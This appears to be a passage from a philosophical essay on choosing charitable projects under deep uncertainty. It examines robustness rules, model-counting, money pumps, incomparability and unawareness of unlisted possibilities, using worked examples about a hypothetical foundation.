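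Harris illustrates the problem with a murder investigation. A detective knows that exactly one person in a room saw the crime, but not which one. If everyone names the same suspect, the detective has good reason to believe them, even though all but one are guessing or lying. In another room, either everyone saw the crime or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer, so the detective learns nothing more after hearing the first person.

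In the first room, agreement matters because it makes the detective more confident that the one real witness is among those who agree. Harris suggests that agreement among models might work the same way, since a larger group is more likely to include an adequate model. But this requires some idea of what an adequate model is like and how well the group covers the possibilities.

When only most of the people agree, the detective can learn little from their agreement without some view of how likely each person is to be the witness. Suppose seven of the ten people in the room name the same suspect. If each person is equally likely to be the witness and the others name suspects at random, the probability that this suspect is guilty is 70 per cent. But if the detective thinks that one of the three dissenters has a 60 per cent chance of being the witness, the majority is probably wrong.

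### Counting one model three times

The same problem affects the hypothetical foundation's five models. Suppose the adviser responsible for M5 splits it into three variants that differ in a detail with no effect on the scores. In each variant, P still scores −50, Q −15, R 6 and N 0. The foundation has learned nothing about its projects, but it now has seven models instead of five.

| Rule | Choice with five models | Choice with seven models |
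|---|---|---|
| Robust satisficing, threshold of 5 | Q (4 of 5) | R (5 of 7) |
| Equal-weight average | P (16) | R (5.7) |
| Starr's domain criterion | P | R |
| Minimax regret | P | P |
| Maximin | N | N |

P's average falls from 16 to −2.9 because the split raises M5's share of the total weight from 20 to about 43 per cent. P was the best option and now looks worse than doing nothing. If the other four models divide the remaining weight equally, P has the highest average only if M5's share is below about 32.5 per cent. Starr's rule switches because P now has the highest expected value under less than a third of the possible probability assignments, down from about 60 per cent.

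Repeating a model doesn't change which action minimax regret or maximin selects, because both rules depend on the most extreme result, however many times it appears. An adviser can still change the selection by adding a model with a more extreme result.

A fixed threshold does not help when one model is split into several. In Mogensen and Thorstad's comparison with elections, the threshold protects against extra candidates, but splitting a model is like giving one voter extra ballots.

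The foundation could fix the count by giving each variant of M5 a third of a vote. This restores the original choices, but it assumes that M5 deserved one vote in the first place. Perhaps M1 and M2 are two versions of one optimistic story and should share a vote. Q and R would then tie, each passing with three votes out of four. To divide the votes, the foundation has to decide how seriously to take each model, which is very close to deciding how probable the model is.

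### The hidden probability

Mogensen and Thorstad trace this connection to the early literature. In 1972 the operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta considered planners whose first decision rules out some long-term plans and leaves others open. They measured the robustness of a first decision by the share of acceptable long-term plans it keeps open, so a decision that preserves six of ten acceptable plans has a robustness of 0.6. They noted that using this measure is equivalent to treating the possibilities as equally probable and maximising expected value, with every acceptable outcome worth 1 and every other outcome worth 0.

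Robust satisficing has the same structure when it counts models. With a threshold of 5, Q passes in M1 to M4 and fails in M5. If each model has a probability of one fifth, Q's expected value on this pass-or-fail scale is

0.2 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 0.8,

compared with 0.6 for R and 0.4 for P. Choosing the action that passes in the most models is therefore the same as assuming equal probabilities and ignoring how far each result is above or below the threshold. This is awkward for people who turned to robustness because they thought that the evidence did not justify any particular probabilities.

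Counting probability assignments instead of models might seem to avoid the difficulty, since nobody has to say which assignment is correct. But a claim that an action does well on most of the assignments needs some way to measure the size of different parts of the set. If the measure says how likely each assignment is to be right, it is a probability over probabilities, and an argument from Leonard Savage shows that this collapses into a single assignment. If assignment *i* has a probability *qᵢ* of being right and gives a model a probability *pᵢ*, then the model's overall probability is

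*q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *qₙpₙ*.

The foundation's advisers were considering equal weights, which give M5 a probability of 0.2, and pessimistic weights, which give it 0.4. If they think each assignment has an even chance of being right, then M5 has a probability of 0.3, M1 and M2 have 0.15 each, and M3 and M4 have 0.2 each. The expected values are then 3 for P, 4.15 for Q and 6.35 for R. The advisers would then have a single set of probabilities and no obvious reason not to choose R by ordinary expected value.

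### A reply that works for probabilities but not for scenarios

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply to Savage's argument, which assumes that exactly one assignment in the set is correct and that people are unsure which. Many philosophers who use probability sets reject this assumption. Someone might say that the chance of people living on Mars in 2500 is "between 20 and 70 per cent" without believing that there is an exact figure they have failed to find. The philosopher James Joyce argues that when the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, the right opinion may be equally imprecise. On this view, the whole set is the correct response, and none of its members is a candidate for being the true one. A measure of how much of the set supports an action is then not a probability, because there is no true assignment to be uncertain about.

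Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is. Counting assignments may seem reasonable only because people tacitly think each one might be correct. Researchers who study deep uncertainty also often say that probabilities are "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct assignment.

The share of a set also depends on how one measures it. Suppose the evidence allows a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 for some event, and an action is acceptable when that probability is below 0.32. The action is then acceptable on 55 per cent of the range. But one could equally well describe the range in odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds run from 0.11 to 1, and the action is acceptable below 0.47, which is only 40 per cent of the range, so a majority has become a minority without any change in the evidence. Even if the measure is not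 a probability, someone has to choose it and defend the choice.

The reply also doesn't defend the more common practice of counting scenarios. If the models are different ways the future might go, exactly one of them will happen. For example, the world's population in 2200 will be larger than today's, smaller or the same, and it makes sense to ask how likely each outcome is. Counting each scenario equally treats them as equally likely, whether or not the analyst says so. Mogensen and Thorstad think that the charge of implicitly relying on probabilities is harder to answer here.

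If the models are moral views, it is less clear that exactly one of them is true. But an adviser can split one moral view into several as easily as one scenario, so the foundation would still have to decide how many votes each view deserves.

### What a defender can still say

Even if the foundation counts models only as a rule of thumb, without believing that they are equally likely, its choice still changes from Q to R when M5 is split into three models. So to trust the rule, the foundation needs some reason to think that its list divides up the possibilities sensibly.

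A stronger defence requires an action to do good in all the models, not just most. Repeating a model can't affect this test. A quarter of the budget for Q and three quarters for R scores 0.75 in M5, so it also scores 0.75 in each of the three identical variants. However, more detailed models rarely have identical payoffs. If R scored 4, 6 and 8 in the three variants, its average in M5 would still be 6, but the mixture would score −0.75 in the first variant and fail the test. An action can also fail because of a single far-fetched model, so the foundation must decide which models are plausible enough to include. That is still a judgement about probability, though a much rougher one than giving every model a weight.

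The foundation could instead require a positive expected value on every reasonable weighting of the models. Q and R both pass under the equal and pessimistic weights, and under every mixture of the two. Splitting M5 makes no difference as long as its variants together keep the same range of probabilities, from 0.2 to 0.4. Savage's argument doesn't apply, because the foundation doesn't have to say how likely each weighting is to be correct. This seems to be the most defensible meaning of robustness across models, but the verdict depends on which probabilities count as reasonable. If a probability of 0.6 for M5 were also reasonable, with 0.1 for each of the other models, Q would fail, with an expected value of −3.8.

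This test does not decide between Q and R, since Q is better under equal weights and R under pessimistic ones. Comparing the models in which each project does well can still simplify the question. If doing well means meeting a threshold of 5, both projects do well in M3 and M4, Q also does well in M1 and M2, and R also does well in M5. R is therefore more likely than Q to do well only if M5 is more probable than M1 and M2 together.

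The foundation may not need an exact probability for every model to answer this. Its two sets of weights give opposite answers, since M5 has 0.2 against 0.4 under equal weights and 0.4 against 0.2 under pessimistic ones. More evidence about M5 could settle the choice, but adding models that repeat the existing ones could not.

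## Whether robustness rules give consistent choices

A foundation that prefers whichever project is better in most models can compare any two projects but may be unable to rank three. The next table shows the scores of three projects, X, Y and Z, in three models.

| Option | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

X is better than Y in models 1 and 3, Y is better than Z in models 1 and 2, and Z is better than X in models 2 and 3. Whichever option the foundation picks, another is better in two of the three models. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces this cycle to Condorcet's 1785 work on elections. A single person who prefers whatever is better on at least two of three criteria can also have cyclic preferences.

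Among the foundation's four options, R beats Q, Q beats N and all three beat P, so there is no cycle. Adding one more project could create one. Suppose S scores 0, 5, 16, 0 and 0 in M1 to M5. S beats R in M1, M2 and M3, but loses to Q in M1, M2 and M4. Then R beats Q, Q beats S and S beats R, so the foundation no longer has a top choice.

Circular preferences can also be expensive. In an example from 1955 that Gustafsson retells, a university offers someone a full professorship at $5,000. They would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and they prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the professor is back at the original offer, has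 $60 less, and still wants to change. Philosophers call someone in this position a money pump.

Giving each option a single number prevents circles, because numbers always have an order. If an option earns 2 points for coming first in a model, 1 for second and none for last, X, Y and Z tie with 3 points each. They also tie if the foundation counts the models in which each scores at least 2. But both methods ignore the size of gains and losses, so the ties would remain if X scored 300 instead of 3 in model 1, or −300 instead of 1 in model 2. An average would reflect both changes, but it requires a weight for each model and a common scale, which many people hoped to avoid by counting.

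### Strict robustness and incomparable options

A strict version of robustness also avoids circular preferences. On this version, the foundation prefers one action to another only if the first has a higher expected value under every probability assignment in the set. If X ranks above Y and Y above Z under every assignment, then X also ranks above Z under every assignment.

However, strict robustness leaves many pairs of options unranked. P has a higher expected value than R under equal weights (16 against 5.6) but a lower one under the pessimistic weights (−10 against 7.1), so the foundation prefers neither.

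P and R are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If they were equally good, any improvement to P would make it the better project. Suppose a donor adds 1 unit to P's score in every model. The improved project, P+1, has expected values of 17 and −9, so it is better than P under both assignments but still worse than R under the pessimistic weights. P would have to gain more than 17.1 units to be better than R under both.

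Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) describes the same pattern in ordinary preferences. Someone may have no preference between two items, and still have none after a small improvement to either. For example, a person might have no preference between life as an artist and life as a banker, and an extra $1,000 in salary would not settle the choice.

### Trading P+1 for R, and R for P

Suppose the foundation has committed its budget to P+1 and gets two offers in turn:

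1. It may exchange P+1 for R. It has no preference between them, so strict robustness permits the exchange.
2. It may then exchange R for P. It has no preference between these either, so it may accept again.

If it accepts both offers, it ends up with P, which is 1 unit worse in every model than the project it started with. The same loss can happen without a swindler. For example, a new director might move the budget to R one year, and the next director might move it back to P after the donor's bonus has expired.

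Gustafsson thinks that arguments of this kind show that rational preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The person must end up with something worse than the original in at least one respect they care about, and better in none, when they could have kept the original. The loss need not be money. In a good money-pump argument, the person must also know the whole sequence of offers in advance, since losing to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality. The foundation can know about both offers before it accepts the first.

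Still, the foundation's loss is a less serious problem than the professor's. The professor prefers each new contract to the last, whereas the foundation finds the options incomparable at both steps, so its rule permits the loss but doesn't require it. Even so, a rule that permits a certain and foreseeable loss seems insufficient.

Defenders of incomparability, including the philosophers Seamus Bradley, Katie Steele and Johanna Thoma, reject the assumption that a rational person judges each choice apart from earlier ones. If the foundation remembers that it gave up P+1, it can refuse to end up with anything that is worse than P+1 under every assignment. It may still exchange P+1 for R, but then it keeps R. The foundation could also compare whole plans at the start. Strict robustness itself would then rule out accepting both offers, because that is worse than accepting neither under every assignment.

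This makes what an agent may choose depend on its history, which can look strange. Suppose two foundations with the same beliefs and values both hold R and are offered P. One may accept, while the other must refuse because it once owned P+1. Gustafsson argues against the related idea that people can escape money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it.

The reply nevertheless seems reasonable for incomparable options. A professor with circular preferences who sticks to a plan has to turn down a contract they would rather have, but the foundation doesn't prefer P to R, so keeping R isn't a worse choice by its own standards. It does need good records and staff who consult them.

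### When the cautious rule refuses free information

Worst-case expected value gives every action a single figure, so it can rank any two actions. But it can lead people to avoid even free information.

Suppose a project will do 12 units of good or 10 units of harm, and everyone agrees that each has a probability of one half. The expected value is

0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−10) = 1,

so the foundation should fund the project rather than do nothing. Someone then offers it the result of a test for whether the project will do good. Nobody knows how accurate the test is. It may be right 90 per cent of the time, or it may be so misleading that it is right only 10 per cent of the time. The evidence allows any accuracy in between.

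If the test is right with probability *a*, a favourable result makes the probability of a good outcome *a*, and an unfavourable result makes it 1 − *a*. Either way, the probability could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The lowest expected value after either result is therefore

0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7.8.

The foundation can work out beforehand that it will reject the project whatever the test shows. If it looks at the result, it will do nothing, which has a value of 0, and if it doesn't look, it will fund the project, which has an expected value of 1. Under the rule, it should therefore refuse to see the result, and even give up as much as 1 unit of value to avoid seeing it.

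Someone with a single estimate of the test's accuracy would not have this problem. If they thought the test was right 80 per cent of the time, they would fund the project only after a favourable result, a policy with an expected value of 3.8. If they thought the test was no better than a coin toss, they would ignore it and fund the project anyway. Free information cannot lower their expected value, because they can always act as they would have without it.

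After a favourable result, the cautious foundation's worst case is that the test is nearly always wrong, but after an unfavourable one, its worst case is that the test is nearly always right. No single level of accuracy fits both. The foundation could avoid the loss by deciding beforehand to fund the project whatever the result, but keeping to that plan would mean ignoring its own rule once it had seen the result.

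Arguments about the long run often involve tests whose value is unknown and may be negative. For example, a historical study might seem to show that economic growth makes wars less likely, but nobody can say whether the past is a good or a misleading guide to the next thousand years. It would still be odd to refuse to read the study because of this uncertainty.

Strict robustness does not require the foundation to avoid the test, but the foundation knows in advance that either result will remove its preference for funding the project. Before the test, funding has a higher expected value than doing nothing under every assignment. After either result, the expected value of funding ranges from −7.8 to 9.8 across the assignments, so the foundation has no preference between the two.

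### Deferring to a better-informed self

Many people think that we should defer to what we would prefer if we knew more. A puzzle due to Hare shows that this is difficult when options are incomparable. Suppose the foundation must choose between two sealed envelopes. One contains the funding for P and the other the funding for R. A fair coin flip determined which is which, and nobody at the foundation knows how it landed. The left envelope also contains a bonus worth 1 unit.

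| Envelope | Equal weights | Pessimistic weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left (P or R, plus 1) | 11.8 | −0.45 |
| Right (P or R) | 10.8 | −1.45 |

The left envelope is better by 1 under both assignments, so strict robustness recommends it. But if the foundation opened both envelopes, it would find either P+1 on the left and R on the right, or R+1 on the left and P on the right, and it has no preference in either case. The foundation therefore prefers the left envelope while knowing that it would lose this preference if it saw what both envelopes contain.

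Hare recommends taking the sugar, which here means choosing the envelope with the bonus. Other philosophers hold that nobody can be required to choose an option if they know it wouldn't seem better with full information. A third response is to blame incomparability, because the conflict can't arise if the foundation ranks one of P and R above the other or considers them equally good.

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, develop this third response using a weaker principle, which they call Negative Dominance. Roughly, one gamble can be better than another only if some possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second. This allows the foundation to prefer the left envelope, since P+1 is better than P. The principle conflicts with incomparability only when two or more people are involved.

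Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and that a slightly improved artist's life is still incomparable with the banker's. A fair coin decides what happens to two people:

| Lottery and person | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1, first person | Artist | Banker |
| Lottery 1, second person | Banker | Artist |
| Lottery 2, first person | Improved artist | Banker |
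| Lottery 2, second person | Improved artist | Banker |

Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker. Lottery 2 produces either two bankers or two artists with better lives than the artist in Lottery 1. If the artists' lives are incomparable with the bankers', each result of Lottery 2 seems incomparable with each result of Lottery 1, and Negative Dominance then implies that Lottery 2 is not better. Yet each person has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, and Lottery 2 gives them a better life if they become an artist. Both people therefore have a better prospect in Lottery 2, which is a strong reason to call it better overall.

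Tarsney and colleagues conclude that these two principles together form an argument against incomparability, and that its defenders would do best to reject Negative Dominance, particularly if they think of incomparability as a failure to settle on one of several complete rankings. Strict robustness works in much this way, because each probability assignment ranks all the options. If every complete ranking puts the improved artist's life above the original one and adds up the two people's prospects, Lottery 2 ranks higher on all of them. This implies that one gamble is better than another even though none of its possible results is better than any of the other's.

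DiGiovanni, who defends incomparability as part of the argument for cluelessness, finds these principles appealing but denies that they settle the matter. They concern patterns of choice across several situations, some of them hypothetical, and do not identify anything about the consequences of P that makes P better or worse than R. DiGiovanni thinks we should form preferences by weighing the consequences, not adjust them afterwards to make the pattern tidier, and gives a similar answer to the money pump.

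DiGiovanni's answer seems right about what consistency can establish. The foundation could adopt equal weights and always choose P over R, or adopt the pessimistic weights and always choose R over P. Either policy would protect it from the money pump, the lost information and the puzzle of the envelopes, but at most one would lead it to the better project. Consistency gives a donor no evidence about whether mosquito nets do more good than harm in the long run. However, the answer doesn't remove the conflict between principles that most people find plausible, and a defender of incomparability still has to give one of them up.

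### An impossibility result for sets of probabilities

An entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's 2026 competition, *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*, extends the difficulty to any rule that picks an action using only a set of probability distributions. The proof needs three principles:

- The choice depends only on what the distributions in the set imply about each action's outcomes.
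- The labels of the actions don't matter. If two buttons swap their effects, the probability of pressing each one swaps too.
- A rational decision-maker who can choose between deciding in their usual way and letting someone else decide differently keeps to their usual way, unless both lead to identical prospects.

Suppose there are two buttons, A and B. Under the first distribution in the set, A makes some event certain and B prevents it. Under the second, A prevents it and B makes it certain. Swapping the effects of the buttons turns each distribution into the other, which leaves the set unchanged. The first two principles therefore require the decision-maker to press each button with 50 per cent probability. The event then has a 50 per cent probability under both distributions.

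The decision-maker can now hand the choice to a deputy who has a 75 per cent chance of pressing A. The event would then have a probability of 75 per cent under the first distribution and 25 per cent under the second. The third principle requires the decision-maker to keep the choice, so they must choose a probability of 50 per cent under both distributions over 75 per cent under the first and 25 per cent under the second.

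Now suppose a coin toss comes first. If it lands heads, someone will press A or B as before. If it lands tails, the buttons don't matter, and the event is certain under the first distribution and impossible under the second. A different deputy would always press B.

| Who decides | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the coin is added: first deputy | 75% | 25% |
| Before the coin is added: decision-maker | 50% | 50% |
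| With the coin: decision-maker | 75% | 25% |
| With the coin: second deputy | 50% | 50% |

The third principle again requires the decision-maker to keep the choice, which this time means choosing 75 and 25. But the prospects are the same as before, so the first principle requires them to choose 50 and 50. Therefore, no rule can satisfy all three principles.

A single probability distribution would avoid this contradiction. If the two distributions were equally likely, for example, every row would give the event an overall probability of 50 per cent, and the third principle would impose no requirement. Worst-case expected value, assuming the event is good, satisfies the first principle but breaks the third. It always favours 50 and 50, so it favours letting the deputy decide once the coin is involved.

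The third principle looks the most doubtful. While the coin might still land tails, planning to press B after heads is a hedge, because B does well under the distribution in which tails does badly. Once the coin has landed heads, a decision-maker who considers only what can still happen has no reason to hedge against tails and goes back to pressing each button half the time. They could avoid the conflict by remembering why they planned to press B, much as the foundation can avoid the money pump by remembering that it gave up P+1. But they would then be giving up the first principle instead, because their choice would depend on more than the outcomes that remain possible.

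The entry leaves several responses open, including revising the third principle and accepting that every way of behaving is wrong in some situations. Strict robustness also partly avoids the problem, because it often permits several actions without selecting one, and someone who accepts it can deny that they must always prefer their own way of deciding. But a foundation that uses strict robustness still has to choose when P and R are both permissible, and the three principles apply to whatever method it uses.

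### A standard of right choice or a procedure for limited minds

These conflicts matter more if robustness is a standard of right choice than if it is a decision procedure. A standard determines which actions are right, even when nobody can work them out, while a decision procedure is a practical way for people with limited time and information to decide. Mogensen and Thorstad borrow this distinction from debates about utilitarianism, in which many utilitarians argue that people do more good by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating the consequences of each action. They treat robust satisficing mainly as a possible standard, partly because there is little evidence about how well it works as a procedure.

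A procedure can be worth using even if its choices are inconsistent. A shopper who buys the first satisfactory apple might pick a different one if someone rearranged the display, but this is a minor fault because the method takes only ten seconds.

In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, Thorstad defends robustness as a procedure for institutions rather than a standard of right choice. The methods that planners use under deep uncertainty deliberately leave out relevant information. Info-gap theory, for example, calculates how large an error a plan can tolerate, but not how badly the plan would fail beyond that point, which matters because any planner would rather fail narrowly than disastrously. Leaving out such information is a sensible way to save effort, but it would be strange for a standard to leave it out, since ignoring a fact doesn't make it irrelevant. The methods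 also include advice on finding new options, consulting experts and building models, which a standard of right choice doesn't need.

This lets Thorstad explain why institutions don't just maximise expected value. Even if the right action is the one with the highest expected value, calculating expected values may be a poor way to find it. Someone who worked out the expected value of every kindness to their family would probably become cold and lose the family's trust. For institutions, the difficulty is mostly cost and error. London's planners had to decide how high to build flood defences along the Thames for the next hundred years. They risked leaving the city centre open to flooding if the walls were too low and wasting billions of pounds if they were too high. Climate models could not reliably predict local conditions that far ahead. Thorstad says that a full probability model adequate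 for such a problem would be enormously expensive, and that many reputable consultants would refuse to build one.

Institutions are also well suited to these methods because they can afford mathematical modelling, often make decisions in groups, and may face stakes high enough to justify months of work.

On this view, a water company can tolerate a rule that might rank plans in a circle or permit a bad pair of trades, because such situations do little harm if they are rare in its work. The company can also keep a record of the plans it has rejected and check that it never accepts a plan that is worse in every model than one it rejected.

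The defence is much weaker for a donor who doesn't know whether an action does more good than harm. Thorstad justifies these procedures partly by saying that they often lead to the actions with the highest expected value. That claim makes sense for flood walls, even if nobody can calculate the expected value exactly. But if the evidence supports some probabilities that favour P and others that favour R, there may be no single expected value for a procedure to approximate. In that case, calling robustness a rule of thumb doesn't explain what it helps the donor find.

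Existing evaluations don't measure long-run results, so the claim that these methods strike a good balance between quality and effort needs better evidence. Researchers could test it on past decisions. For example, they could give teams only the information available in 1960 about a proposed reservoir, and ask some to plan with robust decision making, some to optimise for a best guess and some to use a simple rule such as building 20 per cent more capacity than the forecast requires. They could then compare how the plans would have performed and how much each analysis cost. The study would need many reservoirs in different climates, because each place has experienced only one history and neighbouring places share the same droughts. It would also have to prevent the teams from using what they know about the past 60 years.

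Good results would support the use of robustness for reservoirs, and perhaps for flood walls and power stations. Extending those results to effects over a thousand years would require a reason to think the procedure still works when no one can correct it along the way. Thorstad suggests that the setting in which a method developed can be evidence of what it suits, and notes that Royal Dutch Shell developed scenario planning to manage long-term investments when oil prices and political stability were uncertain. That is some evidence that scenario planning suits other large investments, but Shell could learn within a few decades whether an oil field had paid for itself.

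## Possibilities that no model includes

An action can do good in every model on a list and still do harm overall, because the list may be incomplete. Suppose the foundation finds a new project, T, that scores 9, 5, 8, 6 and 7 in M1 to M5. T does good and reaches the threshold of 5 in all five models. Its expected value is 7 under both the equal and the pessimistic weights, and therefore under every mixture of the two. P, Q and R each failed at least one of these tests. But the advisers scored T only on futures they had thought of, and its largest effects may come in a future that none of the models describes.

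### Two forms of unawareness

Mogensen and Thorstad define unawareness as a failure to consider or conceive of some state of the world, action or outcome that matters to a decision. In the more extreme form of unawareness, nobody involved ever thinks of the possibility. For example, someone thinking about long-run effects in 1800 could not have listed nuclear weapons. Such possibilities can be represented by a catch-all, a single entry for everything nobody has thought of.

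People can believe that there are possibilities they cannot name. The economists Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, show that this belief is hard to represent even in formal models that allow for unawareness, because people in those models have beliefs only about the possibilities in their own picture of the world. Grant and Quiggin think that people reach the belief by induction, since everyone has discovered possibilities that they had previously missed and can see that other people are missing some now. This is a good reason to give the catch-all some weight, but it doesn't show how much weight it should get.

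In the milder form of unawareness, people know a possibility only in outline. Suppose M3 is a future in which people settle other planets. T's score of 8 there might be the average of two equally likely outcomes, 20 if the settlements live in peace and −4 if they fight one another. If the evidence allows any probability of peace from 10 to 90 per cent, T's score in M3 could be anything from −1.6 to 17.6, although the table gives only the single figure of 8.

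One could try to avoid a catch-all by dividing the future into categories that together cover everything. Ten yes-or-no questions, for example, would produce 1,024 categories. DiGiovanni, whose argument for cluelessness rests on unawareness, replies that each category would still be too vague to score. "Settlement of other planets, with a world government and a growing population" covers both wonderful and terrible futures, including many that nobody has imagined. Each category would therefore need its own catch-all.

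### Expected value as an interval

DiGiovanni deals with both forms of unawareness by calculating a range of expected values instead of a single one. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the possibilities that people have thought of, and add the catch-all.
2. Break each of them down into more specific versions, such as peaceful and warring settlements.
3. Give each version a value, and use a probability set for how likely the versions are if someone takes the action.
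4. Calculate the action's expected value under every assignment in the set.

The results form an interval. Like Joyce on probability sets, DiGiovanni does not think that any one figure inside it is the true one.

DiGiovanni compares actions using what amounts to strict robustness, so one action can be better than another even if their intervals overlap, just as P+1 is better than P. An unlisted possibility matters to the comparison only if the two actions would turn out differently in it. If an unforeseen disaster would destroy everything whatever the foundation did, the foundation can ignore it.

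Suppose the advisers give the five models a combined weight of 0.7 and the catch-all a weight of 0.3. If *c* is T's average advantage over doing nothing across all the unlisted possibilities, then

expected value = 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × *c* = 4.9 + 0.3*c*.

If the advisers cannot rule out any average between −100 and 100, T's expected value runs from −25.1 to 34.9, and it is negative when *c* is below about −16. An average of −100 across all the unlisted possibilities would be extraordinary, but an average of −17 is only about a third of the harm P does in M5.

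The weight of the catch-all matters as much as its average.

| Weight of the catch-all | Average at which T's total is zero | Range of T's total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | −133 | 1.65 to 11.65 |
| 10% | −63 | −3.7 to 16.3 |
| 30% | −16.3 | −25.1 to 34.9 |
| 50% | −7 | −46.5 to 53.5 |

If the catch-all's average is limited to between −100 and 100, T is better than doing nothing as long as the catch-all has a weight below about 6.5 per cent. If the range is −15 to 15, T is better even at a weight of 30 per cent, since the total then runs from 0.4 to 9.4. So the existence of unknown possibilities does not by itself make it unclear whether T is better than doing nothing. The dispute is about how narrow a range the evidence supports.

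Even if T were reliably positive, it might not be the best choice. On the five models alone, P is better than T under equal weights and worse under the pessimistic weights, so strict robustness ranks neither above the other.

### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

Setting the average of the catch-all to zero would settle the question in T's favour. People who know nothing about the unlisted possibilities seem to have no reason to expect those possibilities to count for or against T. Nate Soares, who works on risks from AI, reasons this way about forecasts. If he has no idea what form a surprise will take, he can expect his forecast to change more in future, but he has no reason to raise or lower it now.

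DiGiovanni replies that each discovery breaks the symmetry. Suppose the advisers begin by thinking that T's unlisted effects are equally likely to be mostly bad, with an average of −40, or mostly good, with an average of 40, so the overall average is zero. They then discover a small harmful side effect that no model included. This is presumably some evidence that the remaining undiscovered effects are bad too, but its strength depends on how much more likely the advisers were to make such a discovery if the unlisted effects were mostly bad than if they were mostly good.

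If the discovery was twice as likely in that case, the probability that the remaining effects are mostly bad rises to two thirds. The catch-all's average falls to −13.3 and T's expected value to 0.9, not counting the side effect itself. If the discovery was three times as likely, the average falls to −20 and T's expected value to −1.1. T's expected value turns negative when this likelihood ratio exceeds about 2.4. If the advisers had been looking only for harms, they might have found one either way, and the ratio would be close to one. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate the ratio well enough to know whether it is above or below 2.4.

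A reader of DiGiovanni's argument objected that if discoveries show which way an estimate is biased, people should correct it and act on the corrected estimate. DiGiovanni answered that discoveries give reasons to correct it in several directions, with no clear way to weigh them. This is different from having no reason to correct the estimate.

The reply does not show that zero was the wrong starting estimate. Someone who knows that a coin is biased, but not which way, can reasonably give heads a probability of 50 per cent on the first toss and a higher one after seeing it land heads. Donors, however, already have some evidence, because they have discovered that saving lives may change the size of the population and that richer people eat more animals. To keep treating the unlisted effects as balanced, they would have to argue either that these discoveries provide no evidence about those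 effects or that the evidence cancels out exactly.

### Are the known considerations a fair sample?

Another way to narrow the range is to assume that the unlisted possibilities resemble the listed ones. If the five models were a random sample of everything relevant, T's good results in them would be a reason to expect good results elsewhere, just as a pollster can predict an election from a random sample of voters. The resemblance need not be close, because T is still better than doing nothing even if the unlisted effects are moderately bad.

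But people don't discover considerations at random. DiGiovanni points out that they tend to notice what interests them and what comes up in their reading and conversations. Members of a movement may also inherit the concerns of its founders and copy one another's conclusions. Some relevant facts may concern parts of the universe too distant for anyone to observe.

A moderate bias can make a sample nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose that half of all the relevant possibilities are good for T and half are bad. In a fair sample of five, all five would be good only about 3 per cent of the time, so T's record would be strong evidence that most possibilities are good for T. But if good possibilities were five times as likely as bad ones to occur to the advisers, all five would be good about 40 per cent of the time, and the same record would be much weaker evidence.

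The staff who designed T may well have a bias of this kind, while a hired critic might have the opposite one. DiGiovanni claims only that nobody knows the direction of the overall bias, not that people are generally too optimistic about their projects. Assuming the overall bias is zero would be as hard to justify as assuming the unknown effects cancel out.

Researchers could measure such biases over shorter periods, for example by comparing the considerations listed in old plans with the ones that turned out to matter. DiGiovanni suggests similarly testing forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered decisive new considerations at different rates, to see which methods still work as the rate rises. Such studies seem well worth doing. They could show that some ways of making lists are much less biased than others, although applying the results to the next thousand years would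 be a large extrapolation.

Gregory Lewis, another critic of the argument for cluelessness, relies on judgement instead of a sample. Forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, so Lewis thinks similar judgement should be of some use in picking out the actions that do more good. Suppose the advisers judge T's unlisted effects to be good, and those effects average 40 if the advisers are right and −40 if they are wrong. T then has a positive expected value unless such judgements are wrong more than 70 per cent of the time. But if the averages are 400 and −400, an error rate just above 52 per cent makes T's expected value negative. The larger the possible effects, the less bias it takes to do this, and nobody has been able to score judgements about total consequences to see how biased they are.

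### Ordinary uncertainty and everyday choices

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill defend the view that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. They argue that unawareness of some possibilities is no greater an obstacle than ordinary uncertainty. In both situations, people lack information about what will happen but can still weigh the possibilities as best they can, with a catch-all for those they haven't thought of. Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that reasonable estimates vary enough to undermine their case. For example, they don't think any reasonable probability assignment would put the expected benefit of reducing risks from AI as low as 0.001 lives per $100.

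DiGiovanni thinks this seriously underestimates the chance that such work backfires. DiGiovanni also distinguishes the catch-all from a coin of unknown bias. A gambler knows that the coin will land heads or tails and what each result pays, but nobody can specify the outcomes in the catch-all, let alone their values.

This difference may not be decisive. An insurer that has covered accidental damage to houses for 50 years can set a reasonable price for accidents that nobody has listed, because its past claims include many that nobody expected. Greaves and MacAskill therefore seem right that people can sometimes put a sensible number on possibilities they haven't identified. But the insurer relies on a record of total losses, and no such record exists for an action's total effects over centuries. A donor can still choose a number, but can't check whether it is better than a very different one.

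Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that everyday choices involve the same problem. Someone deciding whether to move to another city cannot model the consequences precisely and has certainly overlooked something. Yet few people would conclude that they have no grounds for preferring one option to the other. If unawareness doesn't prevent this comparison, it is unclear why it should prevent comparisons of long-run effects.

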